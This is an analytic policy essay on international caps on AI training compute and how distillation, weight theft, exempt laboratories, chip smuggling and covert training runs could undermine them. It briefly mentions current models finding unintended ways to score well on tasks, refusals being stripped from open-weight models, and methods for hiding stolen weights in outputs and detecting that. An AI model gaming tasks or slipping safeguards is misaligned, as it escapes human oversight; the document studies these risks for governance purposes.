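All of this assumes that the weights stay private. Someone who stole them could use the model as a teacher indefinitely, because account bans wouldn't stop them, and could also train it further. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights fill several terabytes, which makes theft difficult but possible. Other secrets have already leaked. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips.

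Offering a model widely adds to the risk of theft because it puts copies in more data centers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study that Toner cites, sets out five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. RAND found that AI companies could make many improvements immediately, but that defending against stronger attackers would take long-term investment. The upper levels seem the appropriate standard for an above-cap model, because a cap would make it such an attractive target.

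A limit on outgoing data helps protect the weights from theft because they are so much larger than text. Suppose a data center sends its customers 10 billion tokens a day, or about 40 gigabytes. If its connection allowed no more than that, a thief would need 50 days to move two terabytes of weights, even using the whole connection.

Someone who controls a server could still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) proposes having a trusted machine rerun a model's answers and check that they match what the model should have produced, allowing for small differences between chips. In a test on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check slowed theft of the weights by a factor of more than 200, so a theft that would have taken 50 days would take about 27 years. The check does not protect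 against distillation, because the answers a student model learns from are genuine and would pass.

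## What changes if licensed data centers may train above the cap?

A data center licensed to train general models above the cap would be a lawful source of teacher models stronger than any capped model, and it could produce a better one every year. Licenses for narrow tasks, such as driving, carry much less risk because a narrow model is of little use as a teacher outside its field. The danger from a general model depends mostly on who may use it and what leaves the facility.

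### Why proposals include exemptions

A FLOP limit applies to all models, whatever they can do. A company training a driving model on a huge collection of video could exceed 10^24 FLOP, although the model would never write software or help design a virus. Exempting such projects adds little risk and reduces opposition to the cap.

Safety research is a harder case, because researchers need to study strong models to learn how to control them. *Taking control* (2023) proposes giving this work to a single international laboratory. Because the cap would still apply to everyone else, the laboratory's staff could study powerful systems without racing competitors.

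Some authors also want general AI to be built eventually, preferably by one supervised project rather than several rival companies. The exemptions they propose are the widest and matter most for distillation.

### Three designs

Article IV of the MIRI draft lets the agreement's technical body authorize exemptions for medical technology, self-driving cars, tests of model safety and anything else the body's Director-General judges safe. An exempt run may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, an exemption can instead create a presumption of approval. The United States and China can each veto any exemption.

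The article sets no upper limit on an exempt run and does not restrict who may use the finished model. Its phrase about other safe activities could cover a general model, though the draft elsewhere favors research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues foresee a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI, but only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, perhaps decades later.

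Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose opening the MAGIC laboratory on the day the cap begins. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train above the cap, which they suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. It would start with models about as capable as the best of the time and try to make them provably safe. If that worked, it would slowly build more capable ones. If not, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Its first products would be narrow scientific systems, followed by general ones.

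*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a newer plan from the research organization Forethought, is modeled on Intelsat, the organization through which countries jointly built a satellite network. The United States and a small group of allies would pool money and chips, then hire one or more AI companies to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members could still train above 10^27 FLOP outside the project, but only with its approval and with checks that the model does not gain the ability to automate AI research. Forethought presents the plan as a tentative best guess.

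| Design | Limit for everyone else | Who may exceed it | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Any developer with an exemption | Article IV has no rule |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | One international laboratory | The laboratory, after safety checks |
| Forethought | 10^27 FLOP | The joint project, and members with its approval | Two-thirds of the project's votes |

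In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that countries other than the United States and China pool computing power to build frontier models, without a monopoly or a cap on anyone. They fear that countries without such models will depend on suppliers who can cut off service. A cap with one exempt laboratory would add to that fear, since those countries could no longer build their own. They would probably demand guaranteed access to the laboratory's models, which would give more people the chance to collect their outputs.

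### How narrow is a narrow model?

A student model can learn only what its teacher's outputs reveal. A driving model produces steering and braking commands, and a protein model produces the positions of atoms. Someone could use these outputs to train a smaller model for the same job, but a language model would learn almost nothing from them. For models like these, an inspector mainly has to confirm that the developer trained the model that the license describes.

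Medical technology is less clear-cut. A model that finds tumors in scans is narrow, but one that reads patients' notes and discusses a diagnosis needs broad knowledge and careful reasoning in ordinary language. Developers often make such a system by training a general model further. An exemption for "medicine" could therefore license a general model that was built for hospital use but could also serve as a teacher.

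The license should therefore specify the training data and the form of the outputs as well as the purpose. Inspectors could also test the finished model on tasks unrelated to that purpose, such as repairing software. Good scores would show that the model has broader abilities than the license covers.

A student model trained on several narrow teachers can also become broader than any one of them, as *Learning beyond Teacher* showed with mathematics and coding. If regulators license separate language models for law, chemistry and engineering, a developer could collect outputs from each and train one model that covers all three fields. Regulators should therefore assess each new license together with those already granted.

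Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests drawing the line by ability instead. The international project would have a monopoly only on large training runs that aim at especially dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research or designing pathogens. Companies could still train very large models for forecasting, policy advice, teaching or negotiation. Forethought admits that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one.

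Distillation makes that problem worse, because a third party wouldn't need the weights. They could train a student model on the permitted model's answers to give it broad reasoning ability, then add the forbidden skill from another source. The line between permitted and forbidden skills is also hard to draw, since much AI research consists of writing and testing software, which is among the most valuable things companies sell. Forethought compares the rule to the law on financial fraud, which works without an exact list of everything it forbids. Such a rule may deter a handful of large companies under close supervision, but it won't restrain someone who has collected their models' outputs.

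### A teacher that does not fall behind

A model trained before the cap loses its lead as methods improve, but an exempt facility can use the new methods too. If the facility trains a new model with 10^26 FLOP each year, its latest model will always have used 100 times as much compute as the best model trained under the cap. If its training compute instead grew fivefold a year, about the recent rate for frontier language models, that ratio would reach 12,500 after three years.

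A small student could absorb only part of that lead, and the experiments described earlier suggest that a huge teacher may teach it no better than a compact, well-trained one. A facility that serves customers would probably make compact models too, because they are cheaper to run. Some might take less than 10^24 FLOP to train, not counting the compute behind what they learned from the flagship. A license that covers only the flagship might therefore leave out the facility's most useful teachers.

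### Four release policies

A license could require the operator to keep the model inside the facility, or allow the operator to open it to a vetted group or offer it to the public. It could also let the operator release small students distilled from the model while the model itself stays inside. The table lists what enforcement would have to watch in each case.

| Policy | License terms | Users | Outgoing outputs | Weights | Staff |
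|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside use | No outside access | Staff only | Review of every file | One isolated site | Vetting and exit rules |
| Vetted users | Approved users and purposes, no training on outputs | Audits of each user | A log and quota for each user | The facility's own servers | The facility's and each user's |
| Public access | Identity checks and common rules on refusals | Searches for linked accounts | Searches for patterns | Copies in many data centers | Operators at every site |
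| Official students | Ability tests before each release | Anyone, if the weights are public | The students and their training data | Teacher's weights stay inside | Those who select data and run tests |

**No outside use.** This is the safest policy and is close to how MAGIC would begin. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut the site's sensitive systems off from outside networks and divide staff into groups that know only their own part of the work. Scientists would undergo background checks and sign secrecy agreements, with prison as a possible penalty for breaking them. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects.

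Reviewers would still have to read what leaves a licensed data center, because a limit on the rate of outgoing data wouldn't stop a small training set. Five hundred software-repair trajectories, about the number that taught a useful skill in SWE-Gym, contain roughly 16.5 million tokens, or 66 megabytes of text. Under a limit that made stealing a terabyte of weights take months, that file could be sent out in moments. A research paper with a few examples is harmless, but one with thousands of complete model answers in an appendix could be used to train another model.

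Methods can leak as well. One of MAGIC's aims would be to get the same ability from smaller models, which are easier to understand. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if such techniques leaked, other developers might use them to make the largest existing models much more capable. They propose vetting MAGIC's research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

Without an exception for reporting violations, strict secrecy rules that stop staff from leaking the model would also stop them from reporting its misuse. That would weaken enforcement, because staff are the people most likely to notice that somebody is copying outputs or running an unlicensed project. The MIRI draft would void any secrecy agreement that prevents a person from reporting a violation, and would offer whistleblowers asylum. A laboratory like MAGIC would need the same exception to its secrecy rules.

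**Vetted users**, such as a hospital network or a university, could send requests to the model without receiving its weights. As with Anthropic's restricted models, a short list of customers makes unusual behavior easier to investigate, and it also makes quotas practical. Suppose each user may receive a million output tokens a day, enough for about 30 software-repair tasks. One user would need 27 years to collect 10 billion tokens, but only 17 days to collect the equivalent of 500 trajectories in text. The quota would prevent a single user from building a broad training set, but not from teaching a student model one skill.

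Users could also pool what they receive. A thousand of them would collect 10 billion tokens in ten days, so the license should forbid users to combine or resell outputs. The facility could keep a copy of everything the model writes that inspectors can search. If the same passages later appeared in another developer's training data, inspectors could trace them to a user. However, exact matching would miss paraphrased text, and the archive would be a valuable training set for anyone who stole it.

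Some of these users would be governments. Under Forethought's plan, countries that stay out of the project but don't do large training runs would receive cheap, restricted access to its models. That gives them a reason to cooperate, but closing a government's account would cause a diplomatic dispute. The agreement should settle in advance what evidence of distillation is enough to suspend a country's access.

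**Public access.** Opening the model to everyone would spread its benefits furthest. It would also expose the world's strongest teacher to the kind of output collection that Anthropic reported in 2026, and defenses slow distillation but don't stop it. A licensing body would have more power than an ordinary regulator because it could require identity checks as a condition of operating and withdraw the license if the facility neglected them.

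The body could reduce the risk by delaying public access. If efficiency triples each year, permitted models catch up with a 10^25 FLOP model in about two years and with a 10^26 FLOP model in a little over four. A model released after that delay would add little as a teacher, but the public would always use models several years behind the best. The delay also works only if permitted models keep improving, and the MIRI draft's research restrictions are meant to prevent that improvement.

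Publishing the weights would be a much bigger step, because nobody could reverse it. Forethought's plan would require a two-thirds vote to do so. Its draft treaty also calls for "secure" models, defined partly as models that nobody could realistically make unsafe. The *Thomson* team removed a model's refusals within minutes, so current open-weight models would probably fail that test.

**Official student models.** A licensed data center could keep its strongest model on site, use it to generate training data, and release only small models trained on that data. A rural clinic could then run a diagnostic model on its own computer without sending patients' records abroad. Unlike an outside developer, the data center could choose which skills to pass on and test each student model before release.

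The tests would have to cover what the student could do after others modify it, as well as what it can do at release. If its weights were public, developers could train it further within the MIRI draft's post-training limit. Inspectors should also check the training data directly, since the choice of data determines what the student learns.

### Does an official student breach the cap?

An official student can easily comply with a FLOP limit that counts only its own small training run. *Keep the Future Human* adds the teacher's compute to the student's, so the same model would exceed the cap and need its own exemption. That rule is better for exempt facilities because it forces a separate decision on each student.

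The student's abilities determine whether it defeats the cap's purpose. A model that can only perform diagnosis brings nobody closer to a dangerous system. A general student stronger than anything people could train under the cap gives every developer a better starting point, even if it is harmless itself. If the facility released one each year, the abilities available to everyone would keep growing while the legal limit stayed the same. The cap would still restrict who makes advances, but it would do much less to limit how far AI advances.

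Official students are a legitimate way to share benefits if they are narrow or no more capable than models already in public use. Even then, a student that matches an existing model but runs on cheaper hardware makes misuse easier. The facility could offer a more capable student as a service instead of publishing its weights. It could then withdraw the student if problems appeared, although customers might already have distilled it.

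The facility could also share results instead of models. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be scientific advances like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and note that sharing such information with one more country costs almost nothing. A new drug or a catalog of protein structures can help millions of people but has little value for training a general model. Sharing only results wouldn't satisfy people who want AI to help with their daily work, but under the MIRI draft they could still use existing models.

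### Are general exemptions worth the risk?

The best reason for a general exemption is safety research. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for ending their halt is that researchers have succeeded for years in making AI pursue the goals people intend. Researchers who work only with old or small models might build that record on easy problems and then face harder ones when stronger models arrive.

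Scher and colleagues reply that researchers have plenty to study in current models without building stronger ones. Prompts can still defeat these models' safeguards, and the models still find unintended ways to score well on tasks. They also argue that the hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They call relying on advanced AI to do the safety research itself an "irresponsible gamble."

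I'd expect this exchange to favor a small exemption over a large one.

Researchers could start with further training and testing of existing models, which the MIRI draft's exemption for safety evaluations seems to cover. MAGIC's own rule also favors starting with existing models, since it would build stronger ones only after proving the current ones safe. Nobody knows how to prove a model safe yet, so a laboratory that followed the rule might not exceed existing abilities for a long time.

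The other main argument for exemptions is political. Forethought expects companies to accept a rule that steers their research more readily than one that ends it, and thinks that countries sharing in the benefits would have less reason to race. A total ban might never win enough support to take effect. But exemptions can also weaken support. If training above the cap is safe enough for one laboratory, governments will ask why their own important projects can't do it too, and international ownership of the laboratory wouldn't make an unsafe model easier to control. Narrow exemptions largely avoid this difficulty because they depend on what the model can do rather than who owns it.

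A general exemption also concentrates power. Forethought warns that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Its plan would therefore split the encrypted weights among the founding members and give each one a switch to shut down the data centers. But the servers need the whole model to answer a prompt, so splitting the weights protects them mainly while the model is not running. Using a switch to stop a teacher has no effect on students that have already been trained.

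The voting rules could also let the United States release a model alone. It would hold 52% of the shares, enough to decide ordinary matters by itself but short of the two-thirds needed for a release. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but would get no votes. If they bought the full 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or just over two-thirds. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the voting clause in its draft treaty leaves that out.

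In response to similar worries about their own agreement, Scher and colleagues argue that the present race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligent AI. That is a good argument for a cap but a weaker one for an exempt laboratory, because a cap without a general exemption would prevent anyone from having that power for as long as the cap held.

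## What can members do about teachers in states outside the agreement?

Members can make it slow and expensive for a non-member state to train a strong teacher, mainly by controlling the supply of AI chips. Once that state publishes the weights, members can do very little, because developers everywhere, including those in member states, can download the model and train students on its outputs.

### One release supplies everyone

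A model published in a non-member state could teach student models inside member states, just as a pre-cap model could, and under the MIRI draft much of that training would go unreported. The foreign developer would not violate the agreement, because its government never joined, and the student's training would stay well within the cap. If the non-member published a better model every year, student models in member states could also improve every year without any change to the cap.

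American companies' use of Chinese models suggests how ordinary it would look for a company in a member state to use a teacher from outside the agreement. In November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026; IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so an inspector could not detect their use of these models by tracing payments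 to the developers.

The chairmen also point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and include it in other products without disclosing its origin. Most of the uses they describe are everyday, such as customer service and coding. But Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 shows that an American developer can also use a Chinese model as a teacher, which is the use that matters for a cap.

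The supply of open weights may not last. According to the chairmen, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A non-member that didn't release its best weights abroad would be a much smaller problem, since foreign developers would need its permission, or at least an account, to use the model as a teacher.

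### Who could train such a teacher?

Customs records give the best picture of where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. A year earlier, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the shares at 75% and 15%, but it counted only large clusters, so the lower Chinese figure doesn't show a decline. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Based on the shares in *Geopolitics of AI*, about 3 million of these are in neither country.

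Plans for new clusters are harder to see. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds and omits China from its chart of clusters planned through 2030 because so little information is available. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one Chinese site that Epoch AI has studied closely, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

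A country's share of the chips is also a poor guide to who controls them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a company has its headquarters and the country where it operates. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of them involves work in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four positions involve work in Vietnam. Hosting a company's headquarters or its operations does not by itself give a government control. A non-member could host thousands of chips that belong to an American cloud company, and a company based in a member state could train a teacher abroad and bring home the outputs. Members' rules would have to cover their own companies everywhere as well as every data center on their territory.

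The number of chips a state needs depends on the cap. The table assumes a 100-day training run, the chip speed that Scher and colleagues use, and the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. Buildings, power, staff and failed experiments would cost extra.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 116 | $3.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,160 | $36 million |
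| 10^26 FLOP | 11,600 | $360 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 116,000 | $3.6 billion |

Almost any government could afford to break a 10^24 cap, but only a few rich states that had prepared for years could break a 10^27 cap.

But a new model above the MIRI limit is useful as a teacher only if it is better than the published pre-cap models, many of which already exceed the limit. Starting from one of those models would probably take the least compute. A non-member could use the 116 chips in the first row to train a published model for another 10^24 FLOP, ten times the further training the draft allows members.

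Non-members would also be free to improve their methods. If training efficiency triples each year outside the agreement, a 10^25 FLOP run two years after the cap begins would match a 9 × 10^25 FLOP run using the methods available at the start. If the draft's research restrictions held inside the agreement, members would still be training at 10^24 FLOP with the old methods. This is why the MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which Scher and colleagues belong, worries about researchers moving abroad, since few people can advance the frontier and even a handful could make a big difference to a small program.

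### How much time would a partial agreement buy?

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expected a US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere to last until the next developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years."

The first figure now seems slightly too high. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best closed models on sale by about three months, and the best American one by about six. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses scores from the same testing company, shows the lag falling from almost ten months at the end of 2024 to two to three and a half months.

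These scores may overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The comparisons also leave out Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models, so the true lag behind the American frontier is longer than three months.

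An American pause would also deprive Chinese developers of stronger models to distill. That loss might slow them only a little, if Toner is right that distillation probably isn't the main reason they keep up.

Nobody seems to have updated the second estimate. The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg updated in August, so developers elsewhere have little experience with the largest runs. But a third country could match today's open models at once by downloading their published weights. It would need the couple of years only to reach the frontier, and could produce a teacher somewhat better than any public model much sooner.

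### Chip controls

Export controls work best against the largest runs, because few companies make the necessary parts. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. The MIRI team argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no outside country could realistically build a competing industry. Non-members' existing chips would also wear out and become obsolete.

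China's experience supports this, even though it has the world's second-largest AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

The same experience shows that many chips still get through. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) separately estimates that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found signs of this smuggling in official statistics. For those two years, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of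 exports to China.

Even 290,000 smuggled chips would be enough for two simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP if a developer could gather them in one place. A smaller country would have fewer buyers and less money, but it would also need far fewer chips to exceed a low cap. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell it, but according to the House chairmen it still produced what a US government institute identified as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet.

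Controls can therefore keep a non-member from matching the largest data centers, but probably can't keep it from training a moderately better teacher. They also become less effective the later they start. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. If shares stayed the same, the 3 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China would become about 10 million within a year.

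Members' options are different if China is outside the agreement. China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies over 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States, so the United States would have the advantage in a trade fight, but both countries would suffer.

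Many current plans assume China stays outside. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. An alliance formed for that purpose could enforce chip controls well, but it would have to offer China something quite different before they could cap training together.

### Cloud computing and access to models

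Developers can train on chips they rent rather than own. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, notes that some Chinese companies use advanced computing power without taking delivery of a chip. Members would have to close this route too, and it may be the easiest to close. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a rule that applied to these five companies would cover most of it. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would already check what large clusters are used for, whoever rents them.

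Denying cloud computing to a non-member stops it from renting the chips for a large training run, but has no effect on a developer who already has a few hundred chips or on anyone running a downloaded teacher model.

Members could also refuse non-members access to their AI models, as Anthropic already does with customers in China. This would keep some of the abilities of members' models from reaching student models in non-member states, though Anthropic has reported leaks despite its restrictions. It would not stop a developer in California from using a model published in a non-member state as a teacher.

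The ban would also matter less each year. Members would have the better models at first, but if they stopped at the cap and a non-member didn't, the non-member's models would eventually be the ones worth copying, except for any that members' exempt facilities produced.

### Keeping foreign models out

To stop foreign models from teaching models in member states, members would need rules on importing and hosting them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to require an "AI bill of materials" that lists what a product contains. The MIRI team suggests banning imports of AI services from non-member states, mainly so that companies free of the cap don't undercut those bound by it.

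Such rules can work on large companies. Airbnb and DoorDash answered investigators' questions and would presumably obey a ban. Inspectors could check which weights are running in monitored data centers. The foreign developer would also lose customers under a ban, though losing those who were paying nothing would do it little harm.

A small developer who wants a teacher needs only one downloaded copy, and can run it on a cluster small enough to escape inspection. Training a 30-billion-parameter student for one pass over 500 software-repair trajectories takes 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or about three minutes on 16 H100s.

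When a strong teacher model appears outside the agreement, the draft's technical body could immediately lower members' own limits for 30 days unless the council objects. But any limit low enough to catch a three-minute training run would also block ordinary research, and members' own developers would be restricted because of an outsider's decision.

If the foreign developer keeps the weights and sells access, members have slightly more options, because they can block payments and network connections. But the defenses described earlier depend on a provider that wants to stop distillation. A company in a non-member state might welcome the business, and nothing would oblige it to check identities or share its logs.

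Late bans are also expensive and slow to carry out. The House chairmen recall that Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks years after a committee had warned about the equipment. DoorDash estimates that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The chairmen's other main remedy is to build American open-weight models at a competitive price. Under a cap, that would help only as long as a permitted American model could match the foreign one. Publishing an American model stronger than the cap allows would itself supply a teacher above the cap.

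### Reasons to join

The most complete solution is for the non-member to join the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China together to attract nearly all other states. The MIRI team proposes offering newcomers supervised access to members' clusters for beneficial uses, technical assistance, and help with the cost of monitoring. The founding members would do most of the monitoring early on, when it costs the most, so a small country that joined later would pay less.

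This looks like a good bargain for a country with few chips and no frontier developer, which would give up a race it was already losing and get computing power it could not otherwise buy. The offer is less attractive to a state that wants AI for military advantage or has a national champion close to the frontier. The team concedes that companies outside the coalition would lobby against joining, because they stand to make large profits and would bear little of the damage if something went wrong. Their advantage would also grow as members complied.

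A state that refuses to join might still accept a smaller promise, such as not publishing the weights of models trained above the cap and not selling their outputs to developers in member states. The MIRI draft does not provide for this kind of partial commitment. Such a promise would not satisfy people who fear that the state might build superintelligence at home, but it would directly address the teacher problem. Barnett considers a state's refusal of inspections reversible, unlike the release of a dangerous model, so members have good reason to bargain hardest over publication.

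### Sanctions and Protective Actions

The draft's penalties begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. These can make a non-member poorer and may deter one that depends on trade with the members. But these measures can't retrieve a model once its weights are out, so the threat has to be credible before then.

If sanctions failed, Article XII would let members take "Protective Actions" as a last resort. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. An action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking it must publish the action's purpose and targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The article forbids using an action as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. A council led by the United States and China reviews each action afterwards. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberweapon,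 which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

Force could stop a large training run in a known building, but it is much less suited to the teachers discussed here. The article covers "activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and a non-member that trains a coding model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could plausibly deny doing this. A hundred chips are also hard to find and easy to replace, and once a teacher has been published, bombing cannot undo its release.

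Protective Actions against a non-member could lead to escalation. Members would promise not to treat each other's Protective Actions as aggression, but a non-member makes no such promise and may well retaliate with force. Scher and colleagues reply that states would act against a mortal threat whatever the treaty's terms, and that written rules make clear what will provoke an attack and limit abuse. That is a fair point about superintelligence, but it doesn't justify a strike to stop a somewhat better teacher. In either case, a threat to strike a state with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe.

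### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, a member may withdraw from the agreement on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must help the other members make sure it can't train dangerous systems after leaving. It would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions after it left.

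These terms go beyond any that Scher and colleagues found in earlier treaties. They deal mostly with hardware, but a departing state could also take weights, stored outputs and trained staff. If it had hosted an exempt facility, it might leave with the strongest teacher model in the world. Negotiators could reduce this risk by deciding in advance who holds the weights of exempt models and what happens to them when a host withdraws.

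A year's notice also gives a departing state time to do harm. If it stopped cooperating on the first day, it could complete three 100-day training runs before the notice expired. Scher and colleagues mention some stronger safeguards, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses, and data centers located in third countries, which could confiscate them. Each would make withdrawing less attractive, but would probably make joining less attractive too. None would disable a model already running on a small, unlicensed cluster.

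### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Scher and colleagues draw heavily on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and which people generally credit with limiting the number of nuclear states. Like a bomb program, a large training run needs specialized equipment from a few suppliers, and inspectors can look for it. The treaty also shows that an agreement can survive holdouts. North Korea withdrew, built weapons and faced sanctions, but most other countries stayed in.

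Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions were not enough to make North Korea stop. Each failure to stop a nuclear weapons program adds one dangerous state. But if North Korea trained a teacher and published its weights, anyone with a good internet connection could download it. A nonproliferation record that looks respectable for weapons would therefore be poor for teachers.

Comparing chip controls to controls on enriched uranium is also unfair to non-members. Weapons-grade uranium has few peaceful uses, but the chips that train a prohibited model can also run hospital software or forecast the weather. Denying a country these chips therefore harms it much more than denying it a bomb.

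### Sovereignty and open research

Non-members never agreed to the cap, but Article I would still let only members own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Smaller states could reasonably see this as two great powers keeping the technology for themselves. Beijing's reaction to much milder measures suggests how the rule would sound. When the House chairmen asked DoorDash for information, Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the request political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

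Members can defend export and import rules by answering that every country may choose what it sells and buys. To justify interfering inside another state, they have to argue that a disaster there would spread to other countries, which is convincing only when the model is truly dangerous. Many models that violate a cap of 10^24 FLOP won't be, because the cap is set low as a precaution.

Researchers separately object to the limits on their work. The draft would make it illegal for people from member states to fund, host, teach or publish banned research anywhere, and the MIRI team would discourage those with sensitive knowledge from traveling to rogue states. An import ban could also stop a university from examining a foreign model's weights. Scher and colleagues answer that the restrictions would be narrow, affecting thousands or tens of thousands of people. The MIRI team proposes paid positions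 in safer work for those who can no longer work in their field.

Banning research into stronger models may be acceptable, but banning the study of non-members' models would be a mistake. Members need to know how good a non-member's latest release is, and whether it can teach a small student model something new. Licensed laboratories could test it in monitored facilities, provided they didn't train other models on its answers.

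## Could a covert training run produce a teacher without being found?

A covert training run could produce a teacher without being found if the cap is low, because exceeding a low cap takes few chips. A cluster that intelligence services might miss could do a run several times over the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP. Exceeding a cap of 10^27 FLOP takes a data center that draws well over 100 megawatts, which would be hard to hide.

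### One success is enough

Distillation makes an undetected training run more serious because the developer can keep the teacher hidden and release legally trained students. Other developers can then use the students' answers without knowing where the abilities came from. Without distillation, a developer who secretly trained an above-cap model could do little with it in public, because rivals and inspectors would ask how a permitted run had produced it.

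The covert run therefore has to succeed only once. A secret bomb program must make new uranium or plutonium for every weapon, which gives inspectors repeated chances to find it. Their best chance to find a secret teacher is during the training run, because afterwards they are looking for a file and the few chips that run it.

### Chips and days

Under the assumptions in the MIRI draft, one H100 performs about 8.55 × 10^19 useful operations a day. The length of a run follows directly:

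days = total FLOP ÷ (H100-equivalents × 8.55 × 10^19)

The table applies this to four cluster sizes and adds Scher and colleagues' judgment of how easily other states could find each one. The power figures are scaled from an estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 | Chance of being found |
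|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 320 years | Detection difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | Probably found |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Hard to hide |

A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could train a teacher ten times over the MIRI cap in about four months, and it is unclear whether anyone would find the cluster. Training a teacher ten times over a 10^26 FLOP cap in the same time would take 100,000 H100-equivalents, as would reaching a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Covert training is therefore harder to detect under a low cap.

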